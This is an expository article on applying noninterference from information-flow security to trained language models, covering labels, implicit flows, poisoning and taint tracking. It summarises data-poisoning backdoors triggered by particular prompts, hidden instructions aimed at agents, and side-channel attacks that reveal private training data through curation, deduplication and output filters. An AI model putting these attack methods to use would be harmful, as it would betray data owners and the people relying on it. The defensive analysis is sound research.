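# Can noninterference guarantees from information flow security apply to trained neural networks?

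## Background: training data, weights and information flow

Information flow security is the branch of computer security that studies where information goes after a program has read it. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) points out that ordinary access control determines who may open a file but does not limit what a program does with the contents afterwards. Researchers therefore attach labels to data, track them through a computation, and try to prove that protected inputs have no effect on what an observer sees, a property called noninterference. The work began in the 1970s and mostly concerns conventional programs, where a person can point to the line that copies one variable into another.

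A neural network's behaviour comes from its training data, which for a large model has many owners. Some restrict who may read their material, some later withdraw permission, and a few may be hostile. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) observes that developers typically ignore information about ownership, access rights and licences during training.

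### From training data to weights

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A language model takes in text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Training sets the weights using a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. For a language model, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually followed. Calculus is then used to compute a gradient, which measures, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves each weight a little in the direction that should lower the loss.

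Developers do not take these steps one example at a time. They draw a batch of n examples, average the gradients, and update all the weights at once:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here gᵢ is the gradient from example i, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the length of the step. (Most practical methods also rescale the average using earlier gradients, which mixes the data further.)

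Suppose a training batch contains three documents from three owners, and their gradients for one weight are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3. The average is 0.2, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the weight falls by 0.002. Three documents with gradients of 0.2 each would have changed it by the same amount. The updated weight reflects the combined gradient but contains no record of each document's contribution.

Batches in real training are far larger. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on batches of 4 million tokens in sequences of 8,192, so each step combined roughly 500 sequences. The 32-billion-parameter model used batches twice as large. The training data was 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text, which works out at more than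 a million steps for the smaller model. Each gradient also depends on the current weights, which every earlier batch has changed, so a document from one owner early in the run changes the gradient that another owner's document produces weeks later.

This first and largest stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a general-purpose model trained further on a large collection of radiological images. Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as pretraining and usually updates the same weights. The report also describes distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". An owner's text can therefore affect a student model even if the student's developers never had a copy of the text.

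Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) state in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* that any part of the training data can affect the output. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) add in *FlexOlmo* that standard pretraining has no mechanism for tracking or controlling the influence of particular data points, so developers must make a one-time decision about what to include. Ettinger and colleagues published their data, code and intermediate models, which they say researchers can use to trace a model's reasoning back to training data. However, finding a related document in the data does not show how that document affected the weights.

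### Labels and their ordering

A security label is a tag on a piece of data that specifies who may see it or how far it is trusted. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning worked out what structure a set of labels must have for rules about them to make sense. The basic relation is permission to flow, written A → B, which means that information labelled A may move into an object labelled B. Military labels form a chain from unclassified through confidential and secret to top secret, and information may move up the chain but not down.

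Many sets of labels are only partially ordered, meaning that some labels rank neither above nor below each other. Denning describes a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each label is a set of record types, and medical information may flow only into objects whose label includes "medical". Neither medical nor financial ranks above the other, but both may flow into an object labelled with both. The labels are ordered by set inclusion, and three record types give eight labels, from the empty set to the set of all three.

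Denning gives the result of a calculation the lowest label into which all the inputs may flow, known as their join. For sets of record types, the join is the union. Without this rule, a system might allow the statement c := a + b but forbid c := a, and anyone could then copy a into c by running the permitted statement with b set to 0. Similarly, if a may flow to b and b to c, then a must be allowed to flow to c, since two permitted copies in a row would have the same effect. A finite ordering with a lowest label and a join for every pair is a lattice, and most later work on information flow starts from a lattice.

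Labels can also be sets of people, but how they combine depends on which people they list. Wutschitz and colleagues label each document with the users who may read it. If Alice and Bob may read one document, and Alice and Charlie another, then only Alice may read a text drawn from both, so reader lists shrink as data combines. *Information Integrity Policies*, by Li, Mao and Zdancewic, describes a "writer model" in which the label lists everyone who may have affected the data, so these lists grow as data combines.

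For machine learning, Tiwari and colleagues label data more coarsely, dividing the training set into security domains. Each domain contains data that shares one label, such as the code repositories of one project. Each user has an access policy, which lists the domains the model may draw on when answering that user.

### Explicit and implicit flow

A label is only useful if it follows the information along every route, and some routes are easy to miss. Explicit flow passes information by copying a value or computing with it, as in this program:

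```
z := 2 * x
y := z + 1
```

Anyone who sees y can work out x. Implicit flow passes information through a choice that depended on the value. The standard illustration comes from Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, where x is either 0 or 1:

```
y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0
```

At the end of this program y equals x, although no statement copies x into y. When x is 1, the assignment on the second line never runs, and an observer learns the value of x from the fact that it was skipped. Sabelfeld and Myers use a similar program to explain why watching a single run is not enough. A monitor that checks labels at each assignment has nothing to check when the program skips the assignment. Whether a flow exists depends on all the paths the program could have taken.

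Training contains both explicit and implicit flows. The sum of gradients is an explicit flow from the documents in a batch into the weights. Implicit flows come from other training decisions that depend on the data. Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates across trillions of tokens, and when two owners hold the same text, the presence of one copy can determine whether the other is kept. The team also tried four learning rates in one stage of fine-tuning and evaluated the resulting models before choosing a final version, so the data affected the choice of the learning rate η as well as the gradients. An analysis that followed only the gradients would miss both implicit flows.

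### Confidentiality and integrity

The two reasons to control information flows are confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality concerns what an observer can learn about the data, while integrity, in the sense used here, concerns which data could shape the model's behaviour. Sabelfeld and Myers describe them as mirror images, because confidentiality keeps information from reaching inappropriate destinations and integrity keeps out information from inappropriate sources. Li and colleagues draw the same contrast in terms of time, with confidentiality concerning where data will go and integrity concerning where it came from.

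The smallest lattice for confidentiality or integrity has two labels. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) places Public below Secret for confidentiality, and Trusted below Untrusted for integrity. In both lattices, a breach is a downward flow, either from a secret to a public output or from untrusted data to something people rely on.

The idea of treating integrity as a matter of information flow goes back to *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report Kenneth Biba wrote at MITRE for the US Air Force. Biba was concerned with attackers who change how a system behaves by supplying it with false data. He compared a direct attack to a knife assault and an indirect one to secretly poisoning food. He wrote that stopping an indirect attack requires knowing "both the ultimate source and transfer path" of the information. The poisoning comparison suits training data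 because an attacker who plants a document on the web never touches the weights directly.

Integrity is not an exact mirror image of confidentiality. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a system can damage integrity without any outside contact, by computing something incorrectly. A proof that no untrusted document influenced a model would therefore not show that the model's answers are right.

Common questions about the provenance of training data each concern one of the two aims. A firm's restricted documents raise a question of confidentiality. Tiwari and colleagues imagine a company that trains a code-completion model on its own repositories, when each engineer has access to only some of them. If the company uses all the code, engineers may learn about code they aren't allowed to see, and if it uses only the code everybody can read, the model gets worse. The firm trusts the documents and is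 happy for them to influence the answers given to people with clearance. Wutschitz and colleagues consider a harder version, in which an assistant helps a group write a document together and only some of the group know about a secret project. The assistant should then use only material that every member may read.

An expired licence is mostly a question of integrity, because the owner objects that the work still contributes to a product after permission has ended. The text may have been public all along, so nobody learns a secret from it. Shi and colleagues list the expiry of usage rights among the reasons an organisation may need to remove data after training. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes the legal difficulty that consent traditionally covers a specific period, but the trace of the data in the parameters outlasts it.

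Developers can filter out unwanted data before training. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model from Switzerland whose developers applied the crawling permissions that websites had posted as of January 2025 to pages collected as far back as 2013. They estimate that this removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of their multilingual ones. Applying the same filter after training would change the dataset but not the weights. A practitioner interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) raised this problem about deletion requests under the GDPR, the European data protection law. Such requests often involve confidentiality too, because the model may still reveal something about the person who made the request.

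A poisoned source threatens only integrity, because the attacker wrote the planted text and has no need to extract it. The question is whether the source was able to change the model's behaviour. A small share of the data can be enough. In some experiments, as few as 250 malicious documents let an attacker trigger unwanted behaviour with particular prompts.

These cases also call for different guarantees. For restricted documents, the guarantee must apply to each user separately, at the time of use. For an expired licence, it must cover the whole model from a certain date. Investigators often suspect poisoning after something has gone wrong, when they may not know which source to check.

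### A model with one weight

A very small model makes it possible to compare these ideas exactly. Owner A supplies the values 2 and 4, owner B supplies 6, and owner C supplies 12. The "model" is a single number w, and its loss is the average squared distance from the four values:

L(w) = ((w − 2)² + (w − 4)² + (w − 6)² + (w − 12)²) / 4

The loss L is lowest where its slope is zero, so 4w = 2 + 4 + 6 + 12 and w = 6, the mean of the data. The four values are the training set, w is the only weight, and training means minimising L.

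Denning and Denning illustrated their method with a program that reads numbers from a confidential file, adds up those selected by flags in a separate file, and outputs the count, the sum and the mean. The numbers reach the mean by explicit flow, and the flags reach it by implicit flow.

A real network has billions of weights and no formula for the best ones, and unlike the mean in this example, its final weights depend on the order of the batches. The example is simple enough that anyone can redo the training by hand with a value changed or missing. Each owner's values form one security domain, and the possible labels are the eight subsets of {A, B, C}, ordered by inclusion.

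## Noninterference: the definition and what it would mean for a trained model

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference as a requirement on shared computers. One group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does "has no effect on what the second group of users can see". Researchers have since restated the idea for programming languages, hardware and, more recently, machine learning.

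### The 1982 definition

Goguen and Meseguer model the system as a machine that is always in some state. Commands from users change the state, and an output function gives what each user sees in each state. Suppose a group called High works with secrets, and a user called Low has no clearance. For any sequence of commands w, let purge(w) be the same sequence with High's commands deleted. High does not interfere with Low if, for every possible w,

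what Low sees after w = what Low sees after purge(w)

For example, High's commands might create, edit and delete a file that did not exist at the start. The machine must then always return "no such file" when Low requests it. If it returned "access denied" whenever the file existed, Low would learn that High had created it.

Later work mostly states the condition as a comparison of two runs. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, consider any two sequences of inputs, i₁ and i₂, to a deterministic system:

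if Low's inputs are the same in i₁ and i₂, then Low's outputs are the same

The purge form and the two-run form are equivalent. If deleting High's commands never changes what Low sees, then any two sequences with the same Low inputs look the same to Low, because deleting High's commands makes them identical. Conversely, a sequence and its purged version have the same Low inputs, so the two-run form implies that they look the same to Low.

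Small changes in how noninterference is specified can change what it guarantees. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues analysed the specifications of a range of formally verified systems and found that they differ, often in small ways that complicate their security implications.

### Definitions for machine learning

For a trained model, the protected inputs are the documents that a user may not read, and what the user sees is the model's answer. Wutschitz and colleagues treat training and answering together as one random function f. It takes a query x, a dataset D and the set U of users who will see the answer. Write readable(D, U) for the part of D that every member of U may read. The function satisfies noninterference if, for any U, any x, any two datasets D and D′, and any set S of possible outputs,

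if readable(D, U) = readable(D′, U), then Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S]

The definition uses probabilities because training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples. The equation has to hold for every set S, so the whole distribution of answers must match, and users who see a single answer learn nothing from it about the documents they may not read. D′ can be just the readable part of D, so the answers must have the same distribution as if the model had been trained on that part alone.

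Tiwari and colleagues define noninterference for a dataset made up of security domains d₁ to dₘ and a query that arrives with an access policy a. Two datasets match under a if they are identical in every domain that a lists. The model satisfies noninterference with respect to a if, for every query x and every matching pair D and D′, the models trained on D and D′ give the same output distribution. Because the policy comes with the query, one trained system can use different data for two engineers with different access policies who ask the same question.

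This version also covers where the output stops, so it rules out a language model system whose answers run longer when a secret document exists. Many tools for conventional programs use a weaker form, called termination-insensitive, which allows a program to leak information through whether it finishes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of programs that call language models, also uses this weaker form.

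The two definitions treat the randomness of training differently, which matters when a user makes more than one query. Suppose training stores a random bit r and a second bit, which equals r if some secret bit is 0 and the opposite of r if the secret is 1. One query returns the first bit and another returns the second. Each answer alone is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the secret is, so the system passes the test of Wutschitz and colleagues as written. But a user who compares the two answers learns the secret. The test detects this leak if a whole series of queries is treated as a single query. Tiwari and colleagues write the trained model as a function of the dataset alone, which in effect gives both training runs the same random draws, so the second answer changes with the secret.

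### Owner B and the word "all"

In words, both definitions make the same demand. Whatever the permitted documents contain, whatever the user asks, and whatever anyone puts in place of the forbidden documents, the distribution of answers stays the same. The one-weight model shows how much depends on the last of these conditions. Owner A supplied 2 and 4, owner B supplied 6, owner C supplied 12, and training sets w to the mean. Take a user whose access policy lists A and C but not B, and compare training on all the values with training on A's and C's values only:

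| Owner B supplies | w from all values | w from A and C only |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| nothing | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 100 | 29.5 | 6 |

Deleting B's 6 leaves w at 6, because the other three values already average 6. A leave-one-out test, which retrains without one owner's data and measures the change, would therefore show no effect from B. But if B had supplied 10, w would have been (2 + 4 + 10 + 12) / 4 = 7, so B does interfere.

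This also matters to B in practice. If B supplies the value b, then w = (18 + b) / 4, so a user who knows the other values and knows that B supplied one number can work out b = 4w − 18. The leave-one-out effect is zero only when b = 6, but even then the user sees w = 6 and can work out B's number exactly.

Although the 1982 definition works by deletion, it also counts B as interfering, because it applies to every possible sequence of inputs, not only the one that occurred. If B supplies 10, deleting B lowers w from 7 to 6. Showing the user less detail does not prevent the interference. If the user sees w only to the nearest ten, 6 and 7 both appear as 10, but if B supplies 100, w is 29.5 and appears as 30.

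The definition also covers every possible query. A document planted in the training data might change a language model's answers only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. Models trained with and without that document could then agree on a million test prompts and differ on the next one, which would violate the definition.

### Why the property does not belong to a file of weights

In the first row of the table, both ways of training produce the same model, a weights file containing the number 6. Training on only A and C satisfies noninterference for this user and training on everything does not, so nobody can tell from the file whether the guarantee holds. Noninterference is a property of the procedure that turns datasets and queries into answers.

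*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system as the set of all its possible runs. Some security rules apply to each run separately, such as a rule that the system may not write to the network after reading a file. A monitor can check that rule by watching one run, and the system obeys it if every run does. Under noninterference, however, whether one run is acceptable depends on what happens in another. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty.

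Even a perfect log of one training run would not be enough to determine whether the program satisfies noninterference. A program that didn't open B's file in that run might open it when A's data is different, and one that did open it may have ignored the contents.

If a deterministic system violates noninterference, some pair of runs with the same public inputs and different secrets will give different public results. Self-composition is a way to prove that no such pair exists. The analyst joins the program to a copy of itself with every variable renamed, starts both copies with equal public values and unrestricted secret ones, and tries to prove that the public results agree. The proof then concerns single runs of one larger program instead of pairs of runs. *Supporting Secured Integration of Microarchitectural Defenses* (2026) applies this technique to models of processors, by duplicating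 the machine state and checking that the observable parts always match. The check covers every starting state that the secret could produce. For a large language model, it would have to cover every possible replacement for the protected part of trillions of tokens. Retraining once with B's data changed is far easier and can expose a violation, but even if those two runs agree, other pairs might not.

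Clarkson and Schneider also give an example of a safe design that becomes an unsafe product. The design lets a system output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so the set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is. A programmer then builds a version that always outputs the secret bit. The design allows every run of this version, but the version leaks the secret. Training recipes also leave choices open, such as the random seed that fixes the order of the data. If developers train with ten seeds and keep the model that scores best on restricted documents, their choice is an implicit flow from those documents, so a proof of noninterference has to cover the procedure they actually carry out.

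### Interference as a causal effect

Comparing runs resembles a controlled experiment, and Tschantz and colleagues make the connection exact using Judea Pearl's account of causation. In that account, a factor has an effect on an outcome if setting the factor to two different values, with specified other inputs held fixed, gives the outcome two different distributions. They prove that a system has interference from High to Low if and only if, for some fixed choice of Low's inputs, High's inputs have a causal effect on Low's outputs. Noninterference therefore means that High's inputs have no such effect for any choice of Low's inputs.

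For owner B, the experiment holds A's and C's values fixed and sets B's value first to 6 and then to 10. A leave-one-out test compares only B's actual data with no data, so it shows whether B's contribution made a difference compared with its absence. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer may prefer this narrower test, but a guarantee has to cover the other possible settings of B's data too.

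Which inputs are held fixed depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. Tschantz and colleagues, who studied how Google chose advertisements, point out that Google might pass information about a visitor to an advertiser, who then changes the bids sent back to Google. With the advertiser's inputs held fixed, Google's own system could satisfy noninterference even if Google and the advertiser together did not. The same problem arises in distillation, for example when a teacher model is trained on B's documents and a student model is trained on the teacher's outputs, which carry a public label. If the analysis covers only the student's training, the teacher's outputs are held fixed and no interference from B appears. Including the teacher would reveal the effect.

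Tschantz and colleagues also prove that an analyst who can only send inputs to one running system and record its outputs cannot soundly conclude either that interference exists or that it does not. The same record could come from a system that produces those outputs regardless of its inputs, or from one that reacts to an input the analyst never tried. Developers can learn more because they can restart training from the same point with different data. If the training procedure is deterministic, a single pair of such runs can prove interference, but proving noninterference requires an argument from the structure of the procedure.

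### Why joint training fails

Barthe describes the usual argument from structure, a technique called unwinding that Goguen and Meseguer introduced in a later paper. The prover shows that if two states look the same to the observer, they still look the same after one more step. Repeating the argument covers a run of any length.

In ordinary training, this argument fails at the first batch that contains a protected document. In the earlier batch of three documents, the weight fell by 0.002. Replacing the third document, whose gradient was 0.3, with one whose gradient is 0.6 makes the weight fall by 0.003 instead. The two runs began with equal weights but now have different ones, and every later gradient depends on those weights.

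Later steps could cancel the difference, so the failed argument does not prove interference. A counterexample does, and the definition allows any replacement for the protected data. If we replace that data with thousands of copies of one invented sentence and query the model with the first half, a model that learns from its training data will give the second half a higher probability than it did with the original data. If no replacement changed any answer, the model would have learned nothing from the protected data.

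If a developer serves the same weights to everybody and answers do not depend on who asks, a model that satisfies noninterference must ignore every document that even one user is not allowed to read. Noninterference requires that user's answers to be independent of the document, and everybody else receives the same answers, so the document cannot help anyone.

A model trained only on public text satisfies the definition trivially because it ignores the protected data, as Wutschitz and colleagues observe, but it usually gives worse answers. Tiwari and colleagues tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on text from 50 Reddit forums and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The public model averaged 55.5, and a version fine-tuned on all 50 forums averaged 29.8. The size of the improvement depends on the data, and Wutschitz and colleagues found that fine-tuning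 on journal articles helped very little. To learn from protected data and still satisfy the definition, a system has to use different data for different users. Wutschitz and colleagues propose retrieving documents when the user asks a question, and Tiwari and colleagues propose training separate experts.

### Is the definition too strict?

Many useful programs violate noninterference. A login screen responds differently to a right and a wrong password, so what the visitor sees depends on a secret. A hospital's published average length of stay depends on every patient's record. The one-weight model is also a published average, and it would still violate noninterference with more owners. With a million values, changing one of them by a million still moves the mean by 1. Critics conclude that a definition that forbids all this is of little use for machine learning, whose purpose is to extract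 something general from many people's data.

Barthe lists machine-checked proofs of noninterference for several real systems, including the operating system kernel seL4. The seL4 proof covers a variant that permits information to flow through specified channels. But a kernel is designed to keep programs apart, whereas training combines its inputs.

Noninterference restricts only flows that cross a domain boundary, and people choose where to draw the boundaries. Tiwari and colleagues draw them around whole forums and whole code repositories. Their forums range from about 19,000 to about 500 million tokens. Within a domain, training can mix documents freely. In the one-weight example, A's values 2 and 4 share a label, so nobody has to protect one from the other. If A and B merged their firms and gave all their staff access to both sets of data, a user cleared for A's data could also benefit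 from B's.

Wider domains make the rule easier to satisfy because they protect less. If every document is in one domain, training on all of them together satisfies the rule for anyone with access to that domain, but the guarantee no longer protects one owner's documents from another. Narrower domains protect more but raise costs. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that giving each of millions of users a domain would be prohibitively expensive with their design.

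Noninterference also depends on how data is labeled, and the same information can appear under more than one label. If one of C's documents quotes one of B's, the quotation stays in place when B's domain changes, and the model can repeat it to anyone cleared for C without violating noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer excluded from the start the related problem of users inferring secrets from information they are allowed to have.

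The reply therefore works best for an organisation whose documents already have permissions and whose users have different clearances. It does little for a public chatbot whose users all share one policy, because data from any domain outside that policy must not affect any answer. The chatbot's developer has to leave that data out, permit a deliberate exception (declassification), or accept a weaker guarantee. Tiwari and colleagues suggest one such guarantee, ε-noninterference, which limits how far protected data can shift output probabilities.

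### Untrusted data and trusted behaviour

The integrity version of the definition has the same form with different labels. *Wanilla* (2025), an analysis tool for WebAssembly programs, treats integrity as one half of noninterference and confidentiality as the other. For a model, let T be the trusted part of the training data, and let N and N′ be any two versions of the untrusted part. For every T, every such pair, and every query x whose answer people need to rely on,

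f(x, T and N) has the same distribution as f(x, T and N′)

Noninterference for integrity means that untrusted data cannot change trusted behaviour. Wutschitz and colleagues suggest giving each document a second label, for integrity, so that a user can specify which sources an answer may use.

If A and C are trusted but B's value comes from an unknown website, joint training lets whoever controls that website set w to anything. Supplying 3,982, for example, gives w = 1,000. Using the median instead of the mean limits this influence, since the median of 2, 4, b and 12 always lies between 3 and 8. B's value can still change w within that range, so the median gives robustness but not noninterference. Under noninterference, no number of poisoned documents would affect the trusted answers, so 250 would have no more effect than one.

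The developer must also decide which behaviour to protect, and a narrow choice makes the guarantee easier to achieve. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a noninterference theorem for a protected output that follows a prescribed form, where the system chooses from a finite set of actions. Under the theorem, that output has the same distribution for any two datasets that look the same under the authorised policy. The paper calls this "a sufficient architecture, not an automatic property of a language model", and adds that a freely written essay does not become noninterfering merely because something checks the action label at the end.

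Pretraining on public text creates a problem for integrity but not for confidentiality. The designs of Wutschitz and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues both start from a model pretrained on such text. Everyone may already read it, so confidentiality is unaffected, but anyone can publish a web page, so much of the text is untrusted. A system can therefore keep each firm's documents perfectly separate and still use a base model that strangers influenced. To fully satisfy the integrity version of noninterference, developers would have to pretrain the base model only on trusted data or prevent the base model from influencing the answers that people rely on.

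## Taint tracking through training and retrieval

Proving noninterference means reasoning about every possible replacement for the protected data. Taint tracking takes less work because it follows labels through a single run. Each piece of data starts with a label, and the result of every operation gets the union of its inputs' labels. For labels that list sources, the union is Denning's join. If a is labeled {A} and b is labeled {B}, then a + b is labeled {A, B}, and so is a × b, even when b is 0.

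### From one gradient step to a whole run

Suppose the three documents in the earlier batch, whose gradients for one weight were 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3, belong to A, B and C respectively. The weight starts at a random value of 0.5 that depends on nobody's data, so its label is empty.

| Quantity | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0.5 | { } |
| Gradient from A's document | 0.4 | {A} |
| Gradient from B's document | −0.1 | {B} |
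| Gradient from C's document | 0.3 | {C} |
| Average gradient | 0.2 | {A, B, C} |
| New weight, 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.2 | 0.498 | {A, B, C} |

The other weights get the same label, because each document produces a gradient for all of them. Some of these gradients are exactly zero. For example, many models have a separate set of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and a document without a rare word may leave that word's weights unchanged. The label still applies, because the absence of the word is a fact about the document.

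Suppose the next batch comes from owners D and E. The training program computes D's gradient by running the current network on D's text, so this gradient carries {A, B, C, D}. In general, for each step,

new label = old label ∪ labels of all the documents in the batch

This rule never removes a label, so by the end of training, every weight carries the label of every owner whose text appeared in any batch. An answer combines the user's query with the weights, so it carries all those labels too.

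In the one-weight model, w = 6 carries the label {A, B, C}. A user cleared for A and C may see only results whose labels are subsets of {A, C}, so the tracker correctly withholds w, which B's data affects. But it would also withhold w × 0, which depends on nobody's data. The union rule is sound for explicit flows, meaning that it never misses a real one, though it may report flows that have no effect.

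For a trained network, however, the rule provides almost no information. The final label lists everyone whose data the developer used, which the developer could have copied from the dataset's index. The label is the same whether an owner contributed one page or a million documents, and whether the network's answer is about medicine or football. Only a missing label is informative, because it shows that no document with that label entered the weights by explicit flow.

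Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem, called label creep. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) measured how far labels spread as programs ran and found that the spread increased steadily in most programs. Plain taint tracking produced 45.4% less label creep on average than a stricter method that also followed some implicit flows. Many variables in a typical program never touch the sensitive data, whereas ordinary training updates all the weights together.

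### Why small contributions matter

A tracker that tries to fix this by ignoring small contributions can miss a large combined effect. Suppose it drops an owner's label when a document moves the weight by less than 0.0005. In the batch above, B's document moves the weight by 0.01 × 0.1 / 3, or about 0.0003, so the tracker drops B's label. If B owns 3,000 such documents in different batches, all pushing the weight in the same direction, they move it by about 1 in total, and the tracker records none of them.

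A tiny contribution can also reveal the data behind it. If w is the mean of a million values, B's 6 adds only 0.000006 to it. A user who knows the other values can still multiply w by a million, subtract their sum and recover the 6.

Leave-one-out tests don't solve the problem either. Removing B from the four-value model leaves w at 6, so a tracker that dropped any owner whose removal had no effect would relabel w as {A, C} and release it. The user could then work out B's value from w and the other three. The relabelling also leaks B's value by itself, because it happens only when that value is exactly 6, so a user who knows the rule learns the value as soon as w becomes readable.

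The union rule is so coarse that several tools for language models estimate influence instead. *GIF* (2026) describes a method that slightly changes the numerical representation of each part of a prompt and measures how far the model's output probabilities move. This captures sensitivity near the actual prompt, whereas noninterference must hold for every possible replacement of the part being tested. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for influence even where no text has been copied. On a benchmark built for this task, it found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Those figures would be good for a monitoring tool, but NeuroTaint is not sound because it misses some flows.

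*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that comes closer to a guarantee. It identifies the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response cannot copy anything from a message the model did not read. An implicit flow remains, because which messages were kept depended on all of them. Applying the same idea to training would mean training a new model without the less influential documents, so every reduction in the label would require another training run.

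### Implicit flows in the training pipeline

Neural network software stores weights and gradients in arrays called tensors. A tracker attached to the tensors would follow every sum and product during training, but it would miss decisions that developers and their programs make before training or between runs.

Developers sometimes use quality filters to avoid training on private data. They score public examples by their relevance to a private dataset and train only on the highest-scoring ones. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) attacked such pipelines in *Curation Leaks*, using a public pool of 12.8 million captioned images. In one common method, a public image's score is its greatest similarity to any private image. An attacker who knew the public pool and had a list of candidate private images could often tell from the scores which candidates were in the private set. The list of selected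 public images alone also revealed some of them.

The final model can also leak, even though it never trains on a private image. To show this, the researchers planted images with unrelated captions in the public pool, choosing each one so that the filter was likely to select it only if a particular private image was present. A model trained on the planted images shows traces of the odd captions. With 100 private satellite photographs, the attack identified 21.4% of the members at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. To save computation, the researchers scored the attack by whether the filter had selected the planted images, after confirming separately that the captions leave a trace in trained models. The leakage was uneven, and in one medical dataset 98% of the private images had no direct effect on the scores because they were not the closest match for any public image.

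Deduplication creates a similar flow. Some pipelines delete every copy of a repeated item, including the original. An attacker who wants to know whether a picture is in the training set can add a copy with the wrong label, such as "truck" for a picture of a dog. If the original is present, the pipeline deletes both. Otherwise the mislabeled copy survives and the model learns from it, which the attacker can detect by querying the model. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) demonstrates this attack and extends it to near-duplicates and to text. It also shows that deduplicating the data first invalidates the formal guarantee of differentially private training, because that guarantee assumes that one person's data doesn't determine whether another person's data is used.

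Debenedetti and colleagues found further flows in parts of the system that people rarely think of as training. A tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, often builds its vocabulary from counts over the training text, so the vocabulary can reveal rare words in that text. Some services also block a model from repeating its training data word for word. A blocked answer then shows that the text is in the training set. The researchers used this to extract private cryptographic keys, and the attack works even if the model did not memorise them.

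Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before a training run. Wutschitz and colleagues chose theirs by comparing losses on held-out articles from the protected dataset, and they list nine combinations they tried. A choice among nine fixed options can convey very little information, at most log₂ 9 (about 3.2) bits, but noninterference allows none.

The choice of when to stop training can reveal more. Suppose a developer trains the one-weight model on only A's and C's values, starting from w = 0 and taking small steps towards their mean of 6. The developer uses B's value b as a test and stops when the error (w − b)² begins to rise. If b is 6, training continues until w reaches 6. If b is 3, the error begins to rise as w passes 3, so training stops there. The final weight therefore reveals b to within about one step, even though b never enters a gradient.

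Systems that track implicit flows usually label conditions as well as data, so that anything a program does because of a condition carries that condition's label. A filter trained on A's documents would then put A's label on every web page it accepts, and therefore on every weight. Complete tracking would also have to cover people's decisions to restart a run after looking at a chart of losses. Sound tracking of the whole pipeline therefore produces even larger labels than tracking the tensors alone.

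### Labels in a model's context

Most recent work on taint tracking for language models concerns the text a model reads while in use, called its context. This matters most for agents, models that can use tools such as email and web browsers. An agent may read its user's private messages and a stranger's web page in the same context, and the page may contain hidden instructions.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) says that working out how labels should combine inside a language model is an open challenge. For now, according to the paper, one can only assume that the output carries the union of all the input labels. The paper calls the result label explosion, where "every piece of data is labeled as 'everything'" and the labels serve no purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026), by an overlapping group of researchers,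 still describes the problem as open.

The 2026 paper suggests three lines of research. Labels could record how much information an output contains about each source. Researchers could also remove or alter inputs and measure the effect on the model's actions, or trace the computation inside the model. The first two approaches have the same difficulty with small contributions as before. Tracing the computation would avoid it only if the trace covered enough of the model's internals to rule out other routes.

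A context is still easier to manage than a training run. It contains a limited number of messages whose sources are often known, and designers can send sensitive material to a separate agent. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how much this separation helps. The simulation ran more than 9,000 abstract tasks on different networks of agents, without a real language model, and counted the steps that received a high-sensitivity label. Direct links between agents reduced the spread of these labels, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents. Using more agents also helped, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. None of the designs reliably prevented label creep.

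Strict enforcement also makes agents less useful. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tested an agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted attacks. Label checks reduced successful attacks to zero but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on outside information, such as paying the amount on an invoice, and the checks rejected plans that did so.

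### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) give a machine-checked proof of noninterference for programs that call a language model. Their paper, *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, presents the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for writing agents. The paper first appeared in February 2026, and they revised it in July.

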